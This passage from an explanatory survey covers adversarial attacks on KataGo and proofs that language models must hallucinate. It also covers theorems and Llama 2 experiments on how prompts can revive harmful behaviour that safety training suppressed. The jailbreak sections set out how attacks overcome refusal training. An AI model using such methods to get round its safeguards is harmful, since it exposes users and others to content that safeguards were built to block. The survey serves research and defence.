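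They also found an unrelated attack. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. KataGo therefore can't recapture, and the attacker rescues a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against but often lost to new ones. In a match with no attacker, the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games, so the extra robustness seems to have weakened its ordinary play.

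The third defence tested an idea from KataGo's creator, David Wu. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but the ring attack also worked against it.

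The table gives results for all three defences. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it was built from, with the computation used for the defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
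| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer program had little training and the attacker built on the original adversary. The additional training for this attack took less computation than training the program itself.

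The defences gave some protection. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo at far higher settings. But Tseng and colleagues warn that an attacker's progress is hard to predict, since the original adversary had also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly improved.

Patches can also create new weaknesses. The ban on early passing made KataGo lose in certain standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones and the right choice is to pass. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

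There is little sign that this weakness has been fully fixed since 2024. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with. Tseng and colleagues cite another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which resisted ring positions better but not completely. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This improvement in ordinary play may not extend to ring positions, since the earlier hybrid still lost some of them. Settling the question would require training new attackers against the new networks.

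### Why no theorem requires the mistake

A perfect strategy for Go exists because every game must end. Two passes in a row finish the game, and under the rules in these experiments, players may not place a stone that recreates an earlier position. Go has a finite number of possible positions, about 10^172, so players eventually run out of new ones.

One can therefore work backwards, starting by labelling every finished game with its winner. An unfinished game is won for the player to move if some move leads to a game that is lost for the opponent, and otherwise it is lost. Draws can't occur in these experiments because White receives an extra six and a half points for moving second. Repeating this step labels every situation back to the empty board. A program that always chose a winning move when it had one could never lose from a winning situation, whatever its opponent had trained to do.

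Nobody can carry out this calculation for a full-sized board. Wang and colleagues conclude that any real program must have some weak spots. But that doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges rings in particular, since people with only a few months' experience can often find the saving move. A small network is enough to exploit the mistake. The adversary's network uses about a fiftieth as much computation per evaluation as KataGo's, and it judges rings well enough to win, though it sometimes misses a capture.

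Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play, in which a program learns by playing itself, provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Actual training falls short of that ideal. Rings are very rare in normal games, so KataGo had little practice with them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent that is equally strong and plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. They haven't tested this directly.

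### Three reasons why a failure persists

KataGo's mistake differs from the failures in the earlier theorems, and calling them all "unavoidable" would hide the difference. A failure may persist for one of three reasons:

- A proof excludes every system that would avoid it, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where high accuracy and high robustness conflict.
- Avoiding it is possible but costs too much. Perfect play in Go is an example, and human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 may be another with today's methods.
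- Avoiding it looks affordable, but present training doesn't achieve it. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is the clearest example.

A proof always holds for systems that meet its assumptions, but a failure can move between the other two groups as methods and prices change. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that faster ways to generate varied attacks might allow a full defence. They also propose training against a population of different players, or updating the program while attackers are still probing it. If such methods kept failing, the ring problem would begin to look like one that costs too much to solve.

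Years of failed repairs are therefore evidence that a problem is hard to solve with current methods, but they don't prove that it can't be solved. The absence of an impossibility theorem is likewise only weak evidence that a repair is near.

### An attack with no original input

The attacks on images started with a correctly labelled picture and changed it by a limited amount. In the ring attack, the adversary instead plays legal moves, which together with KataGo's replies lead to a position that KataGo misjudges. This position isn't an altered version of an original, so there is no change to measure, and a defender can't object that someone has tampered with the input.

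Tseng and colleagues therefore needed a definition of robustness without a perturbation budget. They call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and, deliberately and without hindsight, consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard. The researchers also measured how much computation an attacker needs for training, and how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more.

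These features make the Go case a closer parallel to misbehaviour in language models than altered photographs are. Someone trying to get harmful help from a chatbot also writes permitted inputs, adapts to the replies and has no original text to stay close to. The same kind of attack can target other models that generate sequences. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that continue chess games. In one attack, the attacker plays the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

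Two differences should make language models harder to defend than KataGo. A Go player has at most a few hundred possible moves each turn, while a chatbot accepts almost any text. The rules of Go also determine who wins, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended applications in general to be harder to defend.

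## False answers: proofs that language models must hallucinate

Hallucination is easier to define mathematically than most semantic misbehaviour because a date of birth, for example, is either right or wrong. Several groups have proved that certain kinds of language models must produce false statements. The proofs attribute these errors to very different causes, and each leaves open different ways to avoid them.

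### Facts that no rule predicts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study a model straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection. To make the conditions as favourable as possible, they assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the world never changes, and that nobody writes a misleading prompt. They consider only arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from the rest of the data. This excludes facts such as the result of a sum.

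Kalai and Vempala's argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. This kind of calibration concerns how often statements appear in text, not how much confidence the model expresses to a user.

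The other ingredient is the missing mass, the chance that the next statement from the same source is missing from the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing's method estimates it as the share of training statements that appear exactly once. A statement removed at random from the data is new to the remaining data only if it appeared once, so the share of such statements is roughly the chance that the next statement is new.

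Suppose a training collection contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further birthday statements would then be new to the model. A calibrated model must make at least about 20% of its own birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It has no evidence about these dates, so it gets about 364 out of 365 of them wrong. Almost 20% of its birthday statements are therefore false, even though all its training data was true. The model may still reproduce the 20 million single birthdays perfectly, since they are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

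The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300 · V/E − 7/√n

where s is the share of training facts that appear once, m measures how far the model is from being calibrated, V and E are the numbers of true and false statements of the relevant kind, and n is the number of training documents. For lunches, V/E is tiny, because there are vastly more meals that a person could have eaten than meals they did eat. For birthdays, it is 1/364, so the third term is 0.82 and cancels the 20% entirely.

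In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the result that applies to birthdays and to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". The third term shrinks to 2/364. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is guaranteed to be at least about 18%.

No proof could raise the lower limit on the hallucination rate much above s, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than that. The model usually repeats facts from its training data and makes up a random new statement with probability s.

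They also point out that books and articles usually appear many times in training text, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent references. Models have done so anyway, perhaps because they lack the capacity to store every title.

### Whether giving up calibration helps

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result doesn't mean hallucination is inevitable. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, which can reduce hallucination but make the model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Calibration on multiple-choice questions isn't quite the kind the theorem assumes, but the change shows that a model need not stay calibrated after further training.

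Das and Srivastava (2026), however, prove in *Innovation* that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, any model that produces statements from outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't change this as long as the model keeps producing such statements.

Both results depend on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers, but not for statements that a model can deduce from others or look up. The framework also has no independent notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia never states, even if the statement was correct. So a model can avoid hallucinating about arbitrary facts by repeating what it has learned, consulting a source or declining to answer.

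### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers one cause of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing with a yes-or-no task, in which a judge has to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones, chosen as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is more than 1/E, where E is again the number of plausible false statements. Then

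writing error ≥ 2 · judging error − V/E − δ

The writing error is the share of the model's output that is false, and V is the number of valid statements. δ (delta) is another measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and real text give to the accepted statements. The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake:

1. The judge accepts some false statements. The model writes each of them with a probability above 1/E, so the share of false statements accepted is no more than the model's total probability of writing them.
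2. The judge rejects some valid statements. Their share of real text differs by at most δ from the model's probability of writing something that the judge would reject.
3. Such rejected output is either false or valid. There are at most V valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so they contribute V/E at most.
4. The two shares of mistakes therefore add up to no more than the writing error plus V/E plus δ. Each kind of statement makes up half of the test, so the sum of the shares is twice the judging error.

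If a well-calibrated model gets 10% of the test wrong, and false statements far outnumber valid ones, at least about 20% of what it writes is false.

Anything that makes it hard to judge answers therefore also makes it hard to write correct ones, and some of these difficulties are easier to remove than others. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word letter by letter before answering, counts reliably. A better model can avoid such errors, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday from unrelated text.

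The inequality constrains models only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because if the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, scaling it up or down would lower the training loss. Later training need not keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight from pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions covered by its database or calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the inequality because the program is badly calibrated.

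### Tests that reward guessing

Models can avoid false answers by abstaining, yet tuned models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday raises the expected score. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers who aim for high scores therefore favour models that guess.

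They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point. They want the leading tests to be scored this way, because a separate test for hallucination would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

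Under all-or-nothing grading, abstaining is never the best-scoring response, which is simple to prove. The claim that this grading is the main reason tuned models hallucinate is a hypothesis about incentives, and it rests on the survey of tests. To test it directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models under the two grading rules and compare how often they hallucinate.

Abstaining also requires a model to detect when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that found signs of hallucination in a model's internal activity, the probabilities it assigns to words, or its answers to follow-up questions. A model could plausibly use such signs to decide when to abstain, though it would still give some false answers if it failed to detect every error.

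### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computer program that answers every question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. The paper uses neither probability nor calibration.

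Their proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models of some kind, at every stage of training, and list all the questions. Then choose the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the list might begin like this:

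| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Truth | No | No | Yes |

The truth is the opposite of each answer in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. If answers can be any text, the truth for each question can also differ from the answers of all the models listed so far. The fifth model, for example, is then wrong on every question from the fifth onwards, and every model makes infinitely many mistakes. The argument works for any collection of models that a program can list, including all those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues say this covers every existing language model.

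The proof's weak point is that it defines the correct answers after the models are fixed, in order to contradict them. Real facts, such as birthdays and capital cities, don't depend on what any model answers. The theorem shows only that every model would give a false answer under some possible set of facts. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it, but the theorem doesn't show that those facts hold for anything people ask.

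Xu and colleagues do name some real tasks that are too hard. Listing every string of 100 letters from a two-letter alphabet would take more than 10^30 entries, and no program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. But a model can fail at these tasks without saying anything false, by replying that it can't complete them. Xu and colleagues concede that a model wouldn't hallucinate if it never answered. They also accept that their theorem for arbitrary computable models doesn't apply to models that get extra information from databases or other tools.

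*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says that, if hallucination is provably inevitable, developers should aim to reduce and manage it instead of eliminating it. That may be sensible advice, but the diagonal argument is a poor reason for it, because it doesn't show how often anyone would encounter an error.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection precise in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They strengthen the theorem by showing that a single set of correct answers can make every computable model wrong on infinitely many questions, then prove that the probability of a user asking one of those questions can still be as small as one likes. Suppose half of all users' questions are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from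 number 21 onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions in its training data and returns a blank for everything else. If long questions are rare and there is enough data, the program will have memorised almost everything that users ask. But for questions of up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, the guarantee requires more than 10^28 examples, all with acceptable answers. Without further assumptions about language, no other method could do much better in the worst case.

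Suzuki and colleagues therefore show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the mistakes people see in practice, which must come from the data or the training method. They don't show how to make real hallucinations rare. Their guarantee also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions, so it doesn't hold when someone deliberately looks for questions the model gets wrong.

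### Valid output or varied output

Another group of theorems concerns whether a program can learn to write new, valid text from examples alone. In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan set this up as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a collection that the program knows. A language here is any infinite set of strings. At each step the adversary reveals another string from the language, and the program has to produce one that it hasn't been shown. The program succeeds if after some point it makes no more mistakes.

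Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) explain in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for any countable collection, some program can succeed. A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. The result surprised researchers because work from the 1980s had shown that identifying the adversary's language from examples is often impossible.

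A program can succeed by giving only answers that are certain to be valid. Suppose each language consists of the multiples of some number, and the adversary has revealed 12 and 24. Any multiple of 12 is then certain to be valid. But if the language is the even numbers, a program that offers only multiples of 12 misses five-sixths of it. In this simple case, the program can eventually identify the language from later examples, but for some collections of languages it never can.

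*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program at first produces a wide range of strings, some of them invalid, and later produces a narrower range to avoid errors. This narrowing is called mode collapse. Kalai and colleagues summarise this research as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

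The conflict is milder if the program doesn't have to produce the whole language. Panigrahi and colleagues cite a newer program that, for any countable collection of languages, makes only finitely many mistakes and still produces at least half of the language. No program can guarantee more than half, because strings that the adversary reveals first don't count.

Panigrahi and colleagues also allow the program to keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. For any rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that a program can generate with that rate of error but no lower. For one collection, an adversary can prevent any given program from producing any correct strings. These collections are uncountable, meaning that their members can't all be put in a numbered list. The languages that computer programs can recognise are countable, so it isn't clear that these limits affect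 real models.

The reassuring results are far from practice too, since they set no limit on how many examples a program needs before its mistakes stop. The game also requires an output at every step, so the program can't answer "I don't know".

### How often models guess in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals and partly correct answers. It therefore doesn't measure how often a model's answers are false overall.

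In late 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on this test, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. But its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Given its hallucination rate, this implies it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and mostly declined to answer the rest.

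Claude Fable 5.1 therefore ranks higher if only correct answers count, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher if wrong answers lose points. This reversal fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary accuracy scores favour guessing, though it doesn't show that those scores caused Claude Fable 5.1 to guess.

The figures also show that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining, but a model that knows little must then leave many questions unanswered. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The model gave wrong answers to only about one in a hundred of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model can have such a low rate and still know very little.

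The best models have improved on both counts at the same time. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero. The top score on the original questions reached 33 in an earlier 2026 ranking and later rose to 44. The current score of 54 comes from a harder set, from which the company removed questions that had become too easy.

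These measurements don't test Kalai and Vempala's theorem. A test would require base models and a count of how often each fact appears in their training data. The measurements have even less bearing on the diagonal argument, because the questions have known answers that a program could store.

Models also make mistakes that none of these proofs predicts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measured the share of easy questions models get right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Computers can easily answer such questions, and the answers usually follow from a rule or appear many times in training text, so better models and training should be able to remove most of the remaining errors.

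## Prompts that bring back suppressed behaviour

Models often have the knowledge to answer harmful requests, but their developers have trained them to refuse. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes answers that people prefer more probable and other answers less probable. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can undo such training, however improbable the bad behaviour has become.

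### A prompt as evidence

Wolf and colleagues treat all of a model's text as if it came from one of two sources, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved, chosen at random before the first word. The ill-behaved source is chosen with a small probability α (alpha), which is that source's weight.

A prompt counts as the opening of the text. If the ill-behaved source is more likely to write that opening than the well-behaved one, the opening is evidence that the ill-behaved source is at work, and the continuation shifts towards it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

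odds of the bad source after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋/P₊

Here P₋ is the probability that the ill-behaved source would write the prompt, and P₊ is the probability that the well-behaved source would. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of P₋/P₊ measures the evidence the prompt supplies for the ill-behaved source.

Suppose α is one in a million, which gives log-odds of −13.8. A weight of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, has log-odds of 4.6. The prompt therefore has to supply the difference, 18.4 units of evidence.

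| Evidence in the prompt | Weight of the bad source afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 18.4 | 99% |

The first ten units barely change the model's behaviour, but the next eight or so change it almost completely. A model can therefore look safe on moderately difficult tests and still be close to failing.

### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues define a measure of how distinguishable the two sources are, which lets them convert evidence into a length of text. The bad source has distinguishability β (beta) if each new sentence it writes adds more than β units of evidence on average, however much text came before. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

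They also give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ (gamma) after any prompt. Then, for any tolerance τ (tau) above zero, there is a prompt of about

(1/β) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/τ) + ln 4]

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + τ. With α at one in a million, τ at 0.01 and β at 5, the formula gives four sentences. With β at 20, it gives one.

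The proof has four steps:

1. Take texts of n sentences written by the bad source. Each sentence adds more than β units of evidence on average, so the whole text supplies more than nβ on average.
2. At least one of these texts must supply more than nβ units, since they can't all fall below their own average.
3. Use that text as the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad source grow by a factor of more than e^(nβ), which exceeds any fixed starting disadvantage once n is large enough.
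4. The model's next sentence is a weighted average of what the two sources would write. As the bad source's weight approaches 1, the model's average score approaches that of the bad source.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, reducing it has little effect on the length. If β is 5, making α a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common protections. If the developer puts instructions to behave well in front of every prompt, the length of text a user needs to bring back the bad behaviour grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the user needs more text than in a single prompt, because the model's own refusals are evidence for the good source. If the developer has the model write N answers and shows only the best one, the user needs ln(N)/β more sentences, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers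 when β is 5.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long texts from the bad source would work if there is also a limit on how much the evidence varies. Such texts could still be very rare among the prompts people send.

### Whether a trained model contains a bad source

A model's output distribution, like any probability distribution, can be split into two parts in many ways. The strong assumption is that one part keeps a fixed weight above zero and continues to behave badly after every prompt.

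A positive probability of bad behaviour is not enough to prove that a triggering prompt exists. A model could give a bad answer one time in a million, whatever text it has just read, and then no prompt could make bad answers more likely. The theorem doesn't apply here because the model contains no persistently bad source, meaning one that would produce long runs of mostly bad sentences. This model's probability of producing such a run shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

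Real models respond to prompts, so the example doesn't describe any of them, but it separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Training rarely makes a bad answer strictly impossible, because language models normally give every possible next word a probability above zero. That is true whether or not training leaves a persistently bad source with positive weight.

The mixture is a natural way to describe a model before RLHF. Wolf and colleagues point out that the training text comes from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and that a model trained to predict this text should infer which kind it is reading. RLHF rewards a model for how it responds, so the model may learn to treat abusive text as a reason to refuse. Text typical of the bad source would then make good behaviour more likely. The theorem would still hold if RLHF left some bad source in the model unchanged, but nothing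 in how RLHF works guarantees that.

The assumption about β can be weaker than the main theorem requires. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence may shrink as the prompt grows, as long as it shrinks slowly enough for the total to grow without limit. If it falls as 5 divided by the square root of the number of sentences, 14 sentences are enough for 18.4 units. If it falls so fast that the total stays below a fixed limit, no prompt can bring back the bad behaviour when α is small enough.

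The assumption about prompt length is the least doubtful. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could, in theory, protect a well-aligned model. But with β at 5, the formula gives a length of 1,000 sentences only if α is around 10^−2,170. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the length needed, so shorter prompts may work.

### Measurements on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their framework on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Nobody can extract the good and bad sources from a real model, so the researchers substituted the chat model itself for the good source. For the bad one, they used a copy that they had trained further on statements showing an unwanted attitude.

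They estimated β at about 20 for a trait called agreeableness and roughly half that for hostility to immigration. In another experiment, they measured how the chat model's behaviour changed as it read more text from a badly behaved stand-in model. They predicted from how the two models' outputs converged that about three sentences would be enough to change the chat model's behaviour, and the observed change came at a similar length. Instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

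Wolf and colleagues also compared the chat model with the version that Meta had not trained to be safe. After a single sentence, that version gave bad answers, while the chat model's answers were all still good. But the estimated β was about five times larger for the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so bringing it back takes less text than its rarity would suggest.

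These results show that a few sentences could overcome this model's training, but they are weaker evidence that the model is a mixture. If the bad stand-in were a part of the chat model with weight α, the chat model would write any text at least α times as often as the stand-in would. The total evidence distinguishing the two could then never exceed ln(1/α). When Wolf and colleagues estimated β, however, the chat model kept behaving well as it read the stand-in's text, and the evidence kept accumulating at about 20 units a sentence. After ten sentences at that rate, α could be at most about 10^−87. The experiment in which the chat model began behaving badly used a stand-in trained on differently formatted text. Some text therefore makes the model behave badly while other text with similar content doesn't, which a single bad source of this kind cannot explain.

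Wolf and colleagues offer a further argument from the model's internal activity. For 100 behaviours, a simple classifier could tell desirable from undesirable statements using a smaller LLaMA model's representations of them, with an average accuracy of 95%. This shows that the model represents the difference between them. A model needs to represent that difference to refuse harmful requests reliably, so the result fits a robust model as well as a vulnerable one.

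The tests covered a 2023 model and attitudes expressed in single sentences. They don't show how a current model would respond to requests for dangerous help, which developers measure directly.

### A lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a mixture of good and bad sources. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording that asks about it. An attacker may change only the query. Each harmful concept has n possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the model assigns each a probability. A jailbreak succeeds if the probabilities of the harmful answers add up to at least a threshold p.

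Each possible set of n probabilities is a point in a geometric space, and the sets that count as a jailbreak form a harmful zone. Su and colleagues assume that changing the query can move the model's point a distance ε towards that zone. They then prove that the chance of a jailbreak is at least

1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and *a* grows with the number of harmful answers on the list. γₛ is a peak density, like the one in Shafahi and colleagues' theorems about images. It is high when training has concentrated the model's possible positions in a small part of the space beyond the attacker's reach.

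The guarantee has the same weakness as theirs. Suppose there are 101 possible answers, 50 of them harmful, with p at 0.5 and ε at 0.2. Using Su and colleagues' approximation for a, the guaranteed chance of a jailbreak is about 96% if γₛ is 1, but the guarantee disappears once γₛ reaches 28. Safety training is meant to concentrate a model's behaviour in the safe part of this space, so there is little reason to expect γₛ to be small.

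The assumption about the attacker matters just as much. Su and colleagues assume that rewording a request can move a model's answers far enough, but whether it can is what a developer would most like to know. They also assume that harmful answers remain on the model's list after training. In a presentation of the work, they limit the impossibility result to current safety training based on RLHF.

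Su and colleagues also used their analysis to improve RLHF, which usually penalises a model for departing from its starting version's answers to the same prompt. For a harmful prompt, those answers may be harmful too, so the penalty pulls the model back towards them. Su and colleagues instead compare the model with its starting version's answers to a safer form of the prompt, which adds safe answers to the ones the model can draw on. On two collections of harmful requests, the average success rate of attacks fell from 42.0% to 37.0% (HarmBench) and from 28.4% to 20.9% (AdvBench). These gains are modest, but they show that part of the weakness came from the training objective.

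### How much reward a limited departure can buy

The penalty for departing from the starting model is also the subject of Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. A reward model scores each answer, and training raises the average score while charging λ (lambda) for each unit of KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average reward for a given prompt then rises by exactly

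λ · [KL(new‖old) + KL(old‖new)]

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so the formula adds the values for both orders. The paper also shows how to estimate this limit before any training, by sampling answers from the starting model.

Suppose the starting model answers a certain prompt harmfully 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. If λ is 0.2, the best training reduces harmful answers to about 0.075%. A smaller λ reduces them further, but never to zero, because the method only multiplies each probability by a positive number.

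Despite the limit, eliminating the harmful answers would change the starting model only slightly more than training does in the example. A model that never gave the harmful answers and kept the safe ones in their old proportions would differ from the starting model by 0.105 units, measured as KL(new‖old), compared with 0.101 for the trained model. The form of the objective prevents the trained model from eliminating harmful answers entirely, and a developer can change that objective. The limit also doesn't apply to methods that delete answers outright or begin with a different starting model.

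In tests on safety and summarising text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, gained clearly less reward than the limit allows for the same departure from the original model. Choosing the best of N answers came close to the limit. Even an optimal score on ordinary prompts might not protect against an attacker, because under the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, choosing among N answers lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only ln(N)/β sentences.

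The reward is a further source of error because developers train the reward model on imperfect human judgements. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the reward model's errors do more damage when they are larger or when λ is smaller. Lowering λ to suppress harmful answers therefore also gives these errors more influence. Under mild assumptions, averaging several reward models shrinks the resulting error in proportion to the square root of their number.

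### Training that keeps every answer possible

A theorem in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* generalises the point about multiplication. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by a positive factor. If harmful answers had a positive total probability before training, they still have one afterwards, since a sum of positive numbers is positive. The theorem covers many forms of RLHF and several related methods.

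The proof is correct, but its conclusion is close to its assumption. It also sets no minimum on the remaining probability, which could be so small that nobody would ever see a harmful answer. And a positive probability doesn't guarantee that some prompt can raise it, as the model with a fixed one-in-a-million error rate shows.

The theorem doesn't apply to systems that set some probabilities to exactly zero. Many systems already do this when they choose each word only from the most probable candidates. That makes certain answers impossible after a given prompt, but another prompt may put the same words back among the candidates. To eliminate a harmful answer this way, the system would have to recognise it in every context, a problem covered by the separate proofs about filters. The paper suggests changing what a model can represent, and states that its results don't show that alignment is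 impossible.

### One smooth function with two jobs

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study the model's internal workings rather than its output probabilities. A model converts its prompt into lists of numbers before processing it. Chen and colleagues consider small changes to these numbers that move the model from refusing a harmful request towards answering it, while preserving the request's harmful meaning as the model interprets it. They call these changes refusal-escape directions and ask whether a model could have none.

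Eliminating every prompt that brings back suppressed behaviour would require the model's main components to compute one particular function on harmful inputs, and giving useful answers requires them to compute a particular function on harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that no single setting of the model's parameters can match both functions exactly if the two differ.

The proof relies on a property of analytic functions, which are especially smooth functions such as polynomials and exponentials. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected region where both are defined. For example, a polynomial that equals zero at every point between 0 and 1 equals zero everywhere. So if the components exactly match the required function on harmful inputs, that determines what they do on harmless ones.

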